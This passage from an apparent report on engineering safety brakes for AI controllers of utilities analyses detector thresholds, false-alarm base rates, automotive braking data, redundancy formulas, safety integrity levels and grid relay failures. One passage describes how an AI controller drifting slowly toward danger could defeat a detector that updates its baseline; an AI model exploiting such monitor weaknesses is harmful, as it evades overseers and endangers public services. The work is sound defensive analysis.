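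A better detector can lower both error rates at once, but a looser threshold is easily mistaken for a better detector. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring the same detector's prediction errors on HAI, an industrial test system with staged attacks. It set both thresholds so that 0.5% of normal development readings would exceed them. On the test recordings, the first method flagged 72.1% of attack readings and the second flagged 38.4%. But the first also flagged 2.19% of normal readings, over four times the intended rate, while the second flagged 0.51%.

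The first method kept some of its advantage when Shi and colleagues compared the two at the same false-alarm rate of 1%, finding 67.1% of attack readings against the second's 43.3%. But they could only find the thresholds that gave this rate afterwards, using labels that showed which readings were attacks, and a utility setting up a new brake has no such labels.

The right threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given the reading. Let *M* be the harm from a missed trip and *F* the harm from a false one. Tripping is worthwhile when

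*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

The trigger can be sensitive if a trip only returns the pump to its old controller, because *F* is then small. A trip that cuts off a town's water should require much stronger evidence.

### Why most trips can be false

Real danger is rare in a well-run plant, so even a very accurate trigger can produce more false alarms than real ones. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for alarms on computer networks in "The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection", and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) returns to it. The same arithmetic applies to a trigger that stops a pump.

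Suppose the brake checks the pumping station once a minute, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The station faces two real dangers a year, and the brake detects each with 99% probability.

- Checks in a year: 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600
- False trips in a year: 525,600 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 53
- Real trips in a year: 2 × 0.99 = 1.98
- Share of trips that are real: 1.98 ÷ (1.98 + 52.56) ≈ 3.6%

So more than 96% of trips are false, although the brake is wrong about only one normal minute in 10,000. (Strictly, the few dangerous minutes should come out of the count of normal ones, but this makes no visible difference.)

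Even a brake that caught every danger would raise the share of trips that are real only from 3.6% to 3.7%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in a million would raise that share to 79% and leave about one false trip every two years.

More frequent checks cause more false trips. At one check a second, the same 1-in-10,000 rate gives about 3,150 false trips a year. Some grid equipment sends data far more often. One testbed in *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) carries a stream of 4,000 measurement frames a second. A trigger that judged each frame separately, and was wrong once in 10,000 frames, would raise a false alarm every two and a half seconds.

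Real false alarms are not independent, although the calculation assumes they are. A dirty sensor may produce bad readings for three hours, which an operator would treat as one problem, not 180. This dependence also makes it less useful to require two bad readings in a row before tripping. If errors were independent, that rule would reduce false trips to about one in 190 years while delaying each trip by a minute. With a dirty sensor, the second bad reading is nearly certain to follow the first, so the same delay prevents far fewer false trips.

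Nor does a figure of 3.6% make the brake useless. There are about 27 false trips for every real one, so the brake is worth having if a missed danger would do more than 27 times as much harm as a false trip. A burst main that floods a street easily meets that test if each false trip means only an hour on the old controller. It may not if each false trip leaves a hospital without water. (What people do when nearly every alarm is false belongs with human operators.)

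### What cars show about automatic triggers

The best measurements of an automatic trigger come from automatic emergency braking in cars, which has been used far more than any safety brake for AI. When sensors such as cameras and radar detect an imminent collision, the system warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does too little. Because it guards against the errors of a human driver rather than those of an AI controller, its success rates do not carry over to an AI that runs a pumping station.

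The largest study of automatic emergency braking comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data. The study combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025). In a later summary, MITRE (2025) reported that vehicles with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. For crashes in which a single vehicle hit a pedestrian or other non-motorist head-on, the reduction was only 9%.

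Studies like this must account for how much each group of cars was on the road. PARTS's follow-up on injuries, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), uses quasi-induced exposure. This method estimates this exposure from crashes that the equipment could not have affected, then checks whether equipped cars have fewer of the relevant crashes than the estimate would predict. The method is reasonable, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the brakes from the habits of the people who buy cars that have them.

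Police reports are much less useful for false trips, because a car that brakes unnecessarily and hits nothing generates no report. The main evidence for false trips is complaints.

The best-known complaints concern "phantom braking" in Teslas. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022 and about 25,900 reports. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but added that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

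NHTSA traced the braking in these cases to cruise control and the Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems, and called it separate from emergency braking, though people often cite the cases as emergency braking failures. In the terms used here, the controller made the error and the driver overrode it. Reports fell sharply after Tesla changed its software in early 2022, to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

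Daimler's trucks are a clearer case of false trips. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks whose emergency braking may stop them for objects that are not there. The agency had 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. It upgraded the investigation in October 2025. Daimler responded that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by 5 mph. NHTSA also found that the three versions of Detroit Assurance, one of the available braking systems, failed at similar rates, while a rival system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on the same models. False trips therefore depend partly on the braking system's design.

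Dividing 347 reports by 250,000 trucks would give a low but meaningless rate, because many drivers never report a brief false stop and nobody has published the miles driven or the number of correct activations. So even for the best-measured automatic trigger, there is a good estimate of how many crashes it prevents but not of how often it activates unnecessarily.

### How the US standard tests for both errors

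In May 2024, NHTSA issued a standard for emergency braking in light vehicles, which most manufacturers must meet by September 2029. The standard, listed in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, has separate tests for missed and false braking.

In the tests for missed braking, the car approaches a dummy vehicle that is stationary, slower or slowing down, and must not hit it. If the dummy is stationary, the car must stop without help at speeds up to 80 km/h, and at up to 100 km/h if a test driver also brakes. Pedestrian tests use mannequins. The two tests for false braking are both run at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used at roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would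 produce.

These tests rule out some crude errors, but two scenarios cannot show how often a car brakes for nothing in ordinary traffic. The tests also use easy conditions, a straight path on a dry road with no bridge overhead and no low sun ahead. Truckers quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 report, blamed false braking on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails along curves, neither of which the tests include. The standard does not apply to heavy trucks, but a car's sensors encounter the same shadows. A car that brakes gently for nothing could also pass, because losing 10 mph over three seconds averages about 0.15 g, well below the limit.

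The standard handles faults in the brake itself better. Unlike a rusted pressure switch at a pumping station, which gives no warning, the system must continuously check for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and turn on a warning light if it can no longer meet the requirements.

Carmakers argue that the standard demands too much detection and will cause more false braking. Their trade group sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The group's head, John Bozzella, warned that without major changes the standard would make equipped cars drive unpredictably and erratically, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

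A car travelling twice as fast needs about four times the distance to stop, so it has to commit to braking while the obstacle is farther away and the sensor evidence is weaker, which can make false alarms more likely. Even so, NHTSA expected its automatic emergency braking rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) proposes moving the main deadline to September 2031. The agency's preliminary tests found that model year 2025 cars do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. This supports the carmakers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but not their claim that meeting it would make driving erratic. Two and a half years after writing the standard, the agency is asking for data on false braking.

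### Detectors on water and grid test systems

Detectors that guard water or power systems have no real-world record comparable to the one from roads. Researchers test them on small plants and in simulations, mostly against attacks they stage themselves. The figures below therefore concern tampered sensors and equipment, not bad decisions by an AI controller.

The most popular test data come from SWaT, a small six-stage water treatment plant in Singapore. Researchers recorded seven days of normal operation and then four days with 36 attacks. On these data, the detector in *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) caught 99.2% of anomalous sequences (missing 108 of 13,495) and raised false alarms on 2.1% of normal ones (342 of 16,496). About 97.5% of its alarms were real.

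That last figure would not hold in a working plant. Anomalies made up 45% of the test sequences, whereas the imaginary pumping station has two dangers a year. With one check a minute and the same error rates, the detector would raise about 10,900 false alarms a year, or 30 a day, and only about one alarm in 5,500 would be real. *Ti-iLSTM* argues that avoiding missed anomalies matters more than avoiding false alarms. That may be defensible if an alarm only puts a message on an operator's screen, but a brake that tripped 30 times a day would never leave the AI in control for long.

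The table shows the same calculation for the results of Shi and colleagues. The tests define and sample anomalies differently, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Detector and threshold | Test system | Anomalous samples flagged | Normal samples flagged | False alarms a year at one check a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ti-iLSTM* | SWaT | 99.2% | 2.1% | 10,900 |
| GeCo, fixed threshold (Shi and colleagues) | SWaT | 68.8% | 1.3% | 6,800 |
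| NSIBF, fixed threshold (Shi and colleagues) | SWaT | 94.1% | 80.3% | 422,000 |
| NSIBF, threshold from recent data (Shi and colleagues) | SWaT | 71.1% | 3.3% | 17,300 |
| GDN, first scoring method (Shi and colleagues) | HAI | 72.1% | 2.19% | 11,500 |
| GDN, second scoring method (Shi and colleagues) | HAI | 38.4% | 0.51% | 2,700 |

In the worked example, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 was enough to make most trips false. Even the lowest rate in the table is about 50 times that.

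Checking a plant against a model has given similar results. The detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found 76.6% of the attack data on SWaT. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.832. This implies that roughly nine in ten alarms were real. On WADI, a water distribution testbed, the F1 score fell to 0.615.

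Grid results vary even more with the choice of detector. *SRLR* reports that one neural network found 99% of attacks on a simulated system that keeps a grid's frequency steady, and that 99% of its alarms were real. Another detector on the same system found 67% of attacks, and only 23% of its alarms were real.

Most of these studies score detectors on individual readings, but a brake needs to catch each danger only once, early enough to act. Some researchers use "point adjustment", which credits a detector with a whole attack if it flags any moment of it. *PhaseNet++* rightly rejects this practice, since an alarm in the last minute of a ten-hour attack would earn full credit. But counting every reading penalises a detector that raises the alarm at once and then goes quiet. Neither method measures the delay before the first alarm, which determines whether the pump stops in time.

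A detector can also score well on average but barely register some attacks. Shi and colleagues split the HAI attacks into 50 intervals and calculated, for each, how often an attack reading scored higher than a normal one. Chance would give 50%. The median interval scored 95%, but the worst scored 25%, which means the detector usually rated attack readings in that interval as less suspicious than normal ones.

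The 80.3% in the table shows how detectors can raise false alarms when a plant's normal behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues set a threshold that only 1% of normal training readings exceeded. On later SWaT recordings, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings because normal behaviour had moved away from the training data. The researchers applied their own scoring method to the detectors' outputs, so these are not the alarm rates of the original products. A detector like this would be useless within days if it were used to trip an AI controller.

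The natural remedy is to keep updating what counts as normal, but a long attack can distort the updates. One attack in the SWaT recordings lasts about ten hours. When Shi and colleagues recalculated the threshold from a 12-hour window of recent data, the attack filled much of the window and began to count as normal. The detection rate of one detector, TranAD, fell from 93.4% to 1.0%. They also tried updating the whole baseline, with a rule that paused updates when alarms were frequent. This worked well for FuSAGNet, which found 71.2% of attack readings with 1.4% false alarms, but GeCo's detection rate fell from 68.8% to 5.2%.

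An AI controller that drifted slowly towards danger could defeat an updating detector in the same way, with no attacker involved. If it let the tank's water level fall a few centimetres every day, each day's level would look normal compared with the previous day's. A fixed limit on the water level would still trip, because it does not change with the data.

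## Redundancy and the odds of a missed or false stop

A well-chosen trigger won't stop an AI system if the switch it activates has rusted in place. Engineers estimate the odds of such a failure from how often the equipment breaks and how often someone tests it. Nearly all the failure records come from conventional protection systems in process plants, power grids and nuclear reactors.

### One channel

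A channel is one path by which the brake can trip, such as the pressure switch wired to the pump motor. Suppose the switch develops hidden dangerous faults, which prevent a trip and give no warning, at an average rate of λ per hour. Staff discover such a fault only at the next proof test, which they run every τ hours.

Just after a test, the switch works. The probability that it has failed *t* hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. That probability climbs in a straight line from zero to λτ, so its average over the interval is half its final value:

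(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance of a missed trip if danger arises at a random moment. The derivation follows *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one hidden fault in about 114 years, and the test interval τ is one year (8,760 hours), the average probability of a missed trip is 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about one demand in 230. Testing every six months would halve this probability.

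The same figure is the average share of time the switch is out of action, here about 38 hours a year. In practice, the switch works all year in more than 99 years out of 100. In a year when it fails, it has been out of action for about six months by the time anyone tests it.

A utility with one such switch could test it every year for a century and never find a fault, so λ has to come from pooled records of many similar devices. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a site with 25 components, each with twice this fault rate. Its operators should expect a test to reveal a fault about once every two years.

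### Two or three channels

Fitting more switches can reduce the risk of a missed trip. In a one-out-of-two scheme, either of two channels can trip the brake, so a trip is missed only if both have failed. The probability that both have failed at time *t* is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval τ. In a two-out-of-three scheme, at least two of three channels must signal a trip. It misses a trip if any two channels have failed. Three channels form three pairs, so the average probability is three times as high, (λτ)².

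With the numbers above, the results are 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. The second switch appears to make the brake about 170 times better.

The calculation assumes that the switches fail independently, but they may not. Three switches in the same damp cabinet rust together, and a technician who misreads the manual may set all three wrongly. Engineers usually allow for such common-cause failures by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's faults affects every channel at once. The independent faults then occur at the rate (1 − β)λ. The shared faults behave like those of a single extra channel, because voting cannot mask them, and they add βλτ/2 to the probability of failure.

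If β is 10%, that extra term alone is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for one-out-of-two and 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ for two-out-of-three, so either scheme misses about one demand in 2,000. Common causes account for about 95% of the first total and nearly 90% of the second. Redundancy has made the brake about ten times less likely to miss a demand, and with β at 10% it can never do much better. A third switch in a one-out-of-three scheme would lower the probability only from 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing β to 5%, perhaps by buying the two switches from different makers and mounting them in different places, would nearly halve the one-out-of-two probability.

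Engineers disagree about how to count shared faults among three channels. The simple model assumes that a shared fault disables all three, but some disable only two, which is enough to defeat two-out-of-three voting. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) therefore doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting, which gives about 9.5 × 10⁻⁴, twice the figure for one-out-of-two. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method* describes a method that also scales the term to the voting scheme. One-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting are therefore about equally good at catching danger only under the simple model.

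The formulas also cover only one part of the brake. A complete brake needs sensors, logic to interpret them and a device that acts on the process. It fails if any of these fails, so their failure probabilities roughly add up. Suppose the pumping station has three voting pressure sensors but only one switch that can cut the motor, with the same λ as before. Leaving out the logic, the total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the sensors plus 4.4 × 10⁻³ for the switch, or 4.9 × 10⁻³. About nine-tenths of the risk comes from the switch, so adding more sensors would waste money. For a brake on an AI controller, the equivalent of the motor switch is whatever disconnects the AI's commands.

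Repairs can also undo the benefit. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a one-out-of-two pair with the same λ, yearly tests and repairs that take a month. Disconnecting both channels to repair one while the process keeps running adds 1.5 × 10⁻³ to the average probability of a missed trip, more than three times the risk from hidden faults. Leaving the working channel in service reduces the addition to about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

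### False trips from faulty equipment

A channel can also send a false stop signal, for example when a loose wire makes a switch indicate high pressure. If each channel does this at a rate *s*, one-out-of-two voting doubles the false-trip rate to 2*s*, because a false signal from either channel stops the pump.

With two-out-of-three voting, one false signal only alerts the staff. A false trip requires a second channel to give a false signal before they repair the first, which takes *r* hours. The first false signal comes at a rate of 3*s*, and the chance that one of the other two channels follows within the repair time is about 2*sr*, so the rate of false trips is about 6*s*²*r*. Shared faults again add a term that voting cannot remove.

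The false-trip formulas in the table come from *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020). The example assumes that each channel gives a false signal once in 100,000 hours, a repair takes 24 hours, and β is again 10%.

| Voting scheme | Average probability of a missed trip | In the example | False-trip rate | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λτ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | *s* | One in 11 years |
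| One out of two | ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2*s* | One in 6 years |
| Two out of three | ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6(1 − β)²*s*²*r* + β*s* | One in 113 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is attractive because it reduces both missed and false trips. One-out-of-two voting reduces missed trips but causes more false ones. Requiring both of two channels to agree makes false trips as rare as two-out-of-three voting does, but it roughly doubles the missed trips of a single channel, to 8.8 × 10⁻³.

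The figure of 113 years depends heavily on β, and the β for false trips may differ from the β for missed ones. In *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck valve actuator, which can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that fail-safe design adds false trips, because a failed component or a power cut also stops the process.

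Voting does not prevent false trips when every sensor correctly measures a harmless event. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a fire detector that responds to reflected sunlight as if it were a flame, and three detectors facing the same window might all do so. With the limit at 6.8 bar, three perfect sensors at the pumping station would all vote to trip on the harmless morning surge. The trigger in the earlier false-alarm example caused 53 false trips a year, which makes one equipment fault in 113 years negligible by comparison.

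Triggers that detect different dangers, such as a pressure limit, a watchdog timer and a detector of unfamiliar inputs, should each be able to trip the brake alone. Making them vote would cut false trips, but it would also block many real ones. If the AI lets the tank run dry, for instance, neither the pressure limit nor the watchdog would trip, so the detector would always be outvoted. Voting suits channels that measure the same thing. With different kinds of trigger, the designer has to keep each one's false trips rare enough for it to act alone.

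### Safety integrity levels

How reliable a brake should be depends on what it protects. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. For a protection function needed no more than once a year, the level is based on the average probability that the function fails to trip when needed. If it is needed more often, the level is based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

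| Level | Probability of a missed trip (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Based on the arithmetic alone, the single switch reaches SIL 2 and either voting scheme reaches SIL 3. The three voting sensors with one motor switch reach only SIL 2, because the level applies to the whole function, not just the sensors.

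The pumping station in the earlier false-alarm example faced two real dangers a year, which puts it in the right-hand column. There the single switch, at 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, reaches only SIL 1. Ye's formula for three voting channels gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is SIL 2. The same equipment rates one level lower in this column because it has to act more often. If a utility replaces a steady controller with an erratic AI, its existing protection might therefore no longer meet the level it used to.

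A brake needs more than a low enough probability of failure to meet a safety integrity level (SIL). The standards also set requirements for its design, such as how many faults the hardware must tolerate, and for how engineers develop and check its software. A utility could not prove that its brake meets SIL 3 by testing it, since that would take thousands of demands.

False trips get less attention. Ye writes that IEC 61511 requires the designer to specify a maximum rate of false trips for each protection function, but that safety engineers often ignore this requirement, and that neither standard provides a formula for the rate. Ye considers false trips partly a safety problem, because frequent ones lead operators to bypass a brake they no longer trust, and every restart is another opportunity for human error.

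### Why the formulas do not fit software and learned models

A pressure switch works until it breaks, and λ is the rate at which that happens. Software does not wear out, but a programming error can be present from the day of installation and do no harm until the program receives an input that triggers it. If the program responds correctly to a simulated pressure rise, repeating the same test every year will not reveal an error triggered by a different input. λ does not apply to such an error, and testing twice as often with the same input does not make a missed trip any less likely.

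For a learned trigger, the more useful quantity is *q*, the probability that it fails to recognise a real danger. The chance of a missed trip is roughly *q* plus the chance that the hardware fails on demand. The brake in the false-alarm example recognised 99% of dangers, so *q* was 0.01. The total is 0.0144 with a single hardware channel and 0.0105 with two-out-of-three voting, both in the SIL 1 range. Tripling the hardware hardly helps because nearly all the remaining risk comes from dangers the model fails to recognise, and 99% would already be an excellent detection rate.

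Running three copies of the model would not help either. All three would make the same mistakes on the same readings, so β is 100% and the two-out-of-three formula gives the same answer as the formula for one channel. Three different models would do better, but if they were trained on the same plant records, they would probably still make some of the same mistakes. Values of β for valves and pressure sensors can't be used to estimate how many mistakes the models would share.

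Even an accurate estimate of *q* goes out of date as the plant changes. Retraining the model may lower *q* for some dangers and raise it for others, and the results of earlier tests no longer apply.

According to Lundteigen and Rausand, the average probability of failure on demand suits a protection function that operates independently of the control system. The average assumes that dangers arise at random moments, regardless of the brake's condition. The stuck level sensor described earlier breaks that assumption because it misleads the AI and the brake together. If one danger in ten arises this way, the brake will miss at least a tenth of all dangers, 200 times the 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ that the formula gives for three voting channels.

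### Standards on AI in a safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the TR 5469 report mentioned earlier, covers conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, AI used inside a safety function, and AI used to design safety functions.

All three could occur at the pumping station. A learned detector that trips the pump is AI inside a safety function, so the odds of a missed trip depend on its *q*. A hard-wired pressure switch that limits an AI controller is a conventional safety function, and the formulas above apply to it fairly well as long as it shares no sensors or wiring with the AI. An engineer might ask a language model to write the logic for the programmable controller that trips the pump. The finished logic would contain no AI, but it could contain software errors like those described above, which engineers would have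 to find by review and testing.

The conventional arrangement is the easiest to justify with numbers, but it cannot catch every danger. A sensible compromise is to let a learned detector switch control from the AI back to the old controller, but to claim no safety integrity level for the detector. The utility then relies on conventional protection for the dangers that could burst a main, and treats anything else the detector catches as an extra benefit.

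TR 5469 imposes no requirements. Its successor is a series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and the first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is subtitled "Requirements". The committee registered that project in May 2024. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, is for a second part that gives guidance on the same three uses. BSI says the scope is unchanged from TR 5469, with specific details on machine learning and general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The examples are in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

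### Relay failures on the North American grid

The best field counts of missed and false trips come from protective relays, which detect a short circuit on a power line or transformer and signal circuit breakers to cut it off. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid, collects reports of relay "misoperations". The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's six regional bodies, explains that the term covers protection that fails to operate, operates late or operates when it isn't needed, so a single count mixes missed and false trips.

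The table gives the totals from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025).

| Year | Protection system operations | Misoperations | Misoperations as a share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The misoperation rate fell in 2024 mostly because relays operated more often. Operations rose by 8% from the year before, while misoperations dropped by 3%. Weather has a large effect on the rate, since lightning causes short circuits that the relays then clear correctly. ReliabilityFirst finds higher rates in the first and last quarters of the year, when its relays operate less often.

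In the region covering the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada, the misoperation rate rose from 8.3% to 12.3% in 2024. NERC attributes this partly to fewer operations and partly to more misoperations, including an unusually high number caused by flooding. A flood that soaks several relays is an example of a common cause of failure.

NERC published its next edition, which covers 2025, on 24 June 2026. A summary by the American Public Power Association (2026) gives no misoperation rate. Texas RE, a regional body, reports that the rate in Texas rose in 2025 but stayed below NERC's overall rate. In the western grid, WECC recorded a rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest it had seen. The fourth-quarter rate was 4.3%, or 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026).

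The 53 misoperations in that last report can be roughly divided into the two errors. Six were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault on the system. Most of the other 47 were probably unnecessary trips, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found to be by far the most common category in NERC's data. WECC considers the six more serious, because the fault stays on the grid longer than designed and relays farther away have to clear it.

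Six in 1,223 is about 0.5%, or one missed or late trip for every 200 operations. This only approximates the probability of failure on demand, because operations are not quite the same as demands. Six events is also a small sample, and WECC says the number was higher than in a typical quarter. Still, the rate is about ten times the 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ in the worked example, even though important lines often have more than one set of relays. The example's λ was invented, so the gap doesn't prove the formula wrong, but the recorded causes suggest that the formula leaves a lot out.

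In the western grid, human error caused 57% of misoperations in 2024 and component failures caused 32%, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). Incorrect settings caused 88 of the 214 misoperations, up from 55 the year before. Every misoperation due to incorrect settings, logic errors or design errors involved a modern, programmable microprocessor relay. Such mistakes tend to appear in new installations, nearly all of which use microprocessor relays, so this is not strong evidence that older relays were better. WECC suggests that unfamiliar ways of configuring the new relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed.

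The balance was different in ReliabilityFirst's region between 2020 and 2024, where component failures caused 44% of misoperations, human performance caused 39%, and the rest had unknown or other causes. Random hardware faults can explain at most about half of the total in either region. Both sets of figures combine missed and false trips, so they don't show what causes missed trips in particular. However, WECC attributes all three of its slow trips during faults in the third quarter of 2025 to incorrect settings.

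Maintenance causes some of the failures. ReliabilityFirst has a category for "as-left" errors, such as test switches left open and settings entered into the wrong relay. The misoperation with the highest risk score in its region in 2024 was an as-left error in which the protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault.

The formula λτ/2 excludes such errors because it holds only if every test leaves the equipment as good as new. Suppose one test in 200 leaves the pressure switch disconnected until the next test. That adds 5 × 10⁻³ to the average probability of a missed trip, which is more than the 4.4 × 10⁻³ from random faults. Testing more often would not reduce this added probability, since every test brings the same chance of a mistake. Briefly checking after each test that the switch can still stop the pump would help much more.

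Misoperations matter most when the grid is already under stress. They occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events in NERC's analysis for 2024, although few such events grow into the cascades of trips that cause large blackouts.

### Process plants and reactors

Process plants usually record failures per hour of service for each type of equipment, not as a share of operations. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, a Norwegian handbook by Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), gives these rates for sensors, valves and other parts, along with values of β. The recorded rates include more than random hardware faults, so the handbook also estimates what fraction of the failures are of that kind. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues derived the values of β from operational records for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), part of a project on accident risk in the petroleum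 industry.

An hourly fault rate gives a probability only when combined with a test interval. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve deep in a subsea oil well that has 8 × 10⁻⁶ hidden dangerous faults per hour and is tested every six months. By the formula, it would miss about one demand in 57. If the operator keeps the well running during the month it takes to hire a rig and repair a failed valve, the figure rises to about one in 43. These numbers are illustrative, not field data, but they show why relay and process-plant data are hard to compare. A valve's rate of missed demands depends on how often it is tested, while a relay's misoperation rate depends on the number of storms.

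Reactor shutdown systems drop control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. They have so much redundancy that complete failures are too rare to count, so analysts calculate the probability of one from the failure records of individual components. To do this, they build a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of component failures that would prevent a shutdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Study* used this method for all US commercial reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, with failure data from 1984 to 1998 and models of two plant designs. The commission also applied it to Combustion Engineering reactors, whose shutdown systems came in four variations.

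An estimate from a fault tree is based only partly on field data. The failure rates of breakers and sensors come from records, but the analyst decides which components might fail together, and in a highly redundant system that decision can determine most of the result. The studies estimate unavailability, which covers missed trips, so they give no rate for false trips. Their data are also from before 1999. Digital controls have since introduced configuration errors and unexpected interactions between software and hardware, which models built around hardware faults do not always represent. Reports of digital failures often describe the function that was lost rather than the component that failed, which makes it hard to calculate λ or β for these failures.

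## What happens after the stop: safe states and restart

A successful trip does not always end the danger. When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station shut down automatically, as designed, but all three later melted down. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, about 6 or 7% of full power at first and about 1% an hour later. According to TEPCO, the plant's operator, the tsunami flooded many of the power panels and stopped the emergency generators of every unit but one. Units 1 to 3 then lost all cooling that ran on AC power.

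"Off" was therefore not a safe state for those reactors. To choose a safe state, a designer has to ask what the process will do once the equipment stops and how long it can stay that way.

### Where "off" is unsafe

Suppose a chemical reactor mixes two liquids that give off heat as they react. Cutting all the power stops the stirrer and the cooling pump but not the reaction, so the mixture heats up, reacts faster and may burst the vessel. A safer shutdown closes the feed valves first, keeps cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then cuts the power. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. US workplace safety law allows for it by requiring a court that orders people out of a dangerous plant to let those needed for an orderly shutdown stay.

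At the imaginary pumping station, the water in the tank determines how long the pump can safely stay off. If the tank holds 500 cubic metres and the town uses 60 an hour, the water lasts a little over eight hours. If firefighters draw another 90 an hour, it lasts about three hours and twenty minutes.

Once the tank is empty, pressure in the pipes falls and the water may become unsafe to drink. Old pipes have cracks that normally let clean water out, but when the pressure inside drops below that of the groundwater outside, dirty water can enter through the same cracks. The utility may then have to flush the pipes, test the water and tell people to boil it, even though the pump is running again. The safe state for a water network is therefore one that keeps the pipes under pressure, with the AI disconnected if necessary.

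Large water plants can also take days to recover. Perez imagines an AI that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants, and points out that halting the AI would not restore the water supply. He adds that the scenario has a partial precedent, since a cyanobacteria bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

Gas and coal power plants produce little heat after their fuel is cut off, but they still need some electricity. The hot turbine shaft has to keep turning slowly as it cools, or it may bend, and its bearings need oil throughout. A nuclear plant needs cooling for far longer, so its safe state has to include cooling as well as shutdown.

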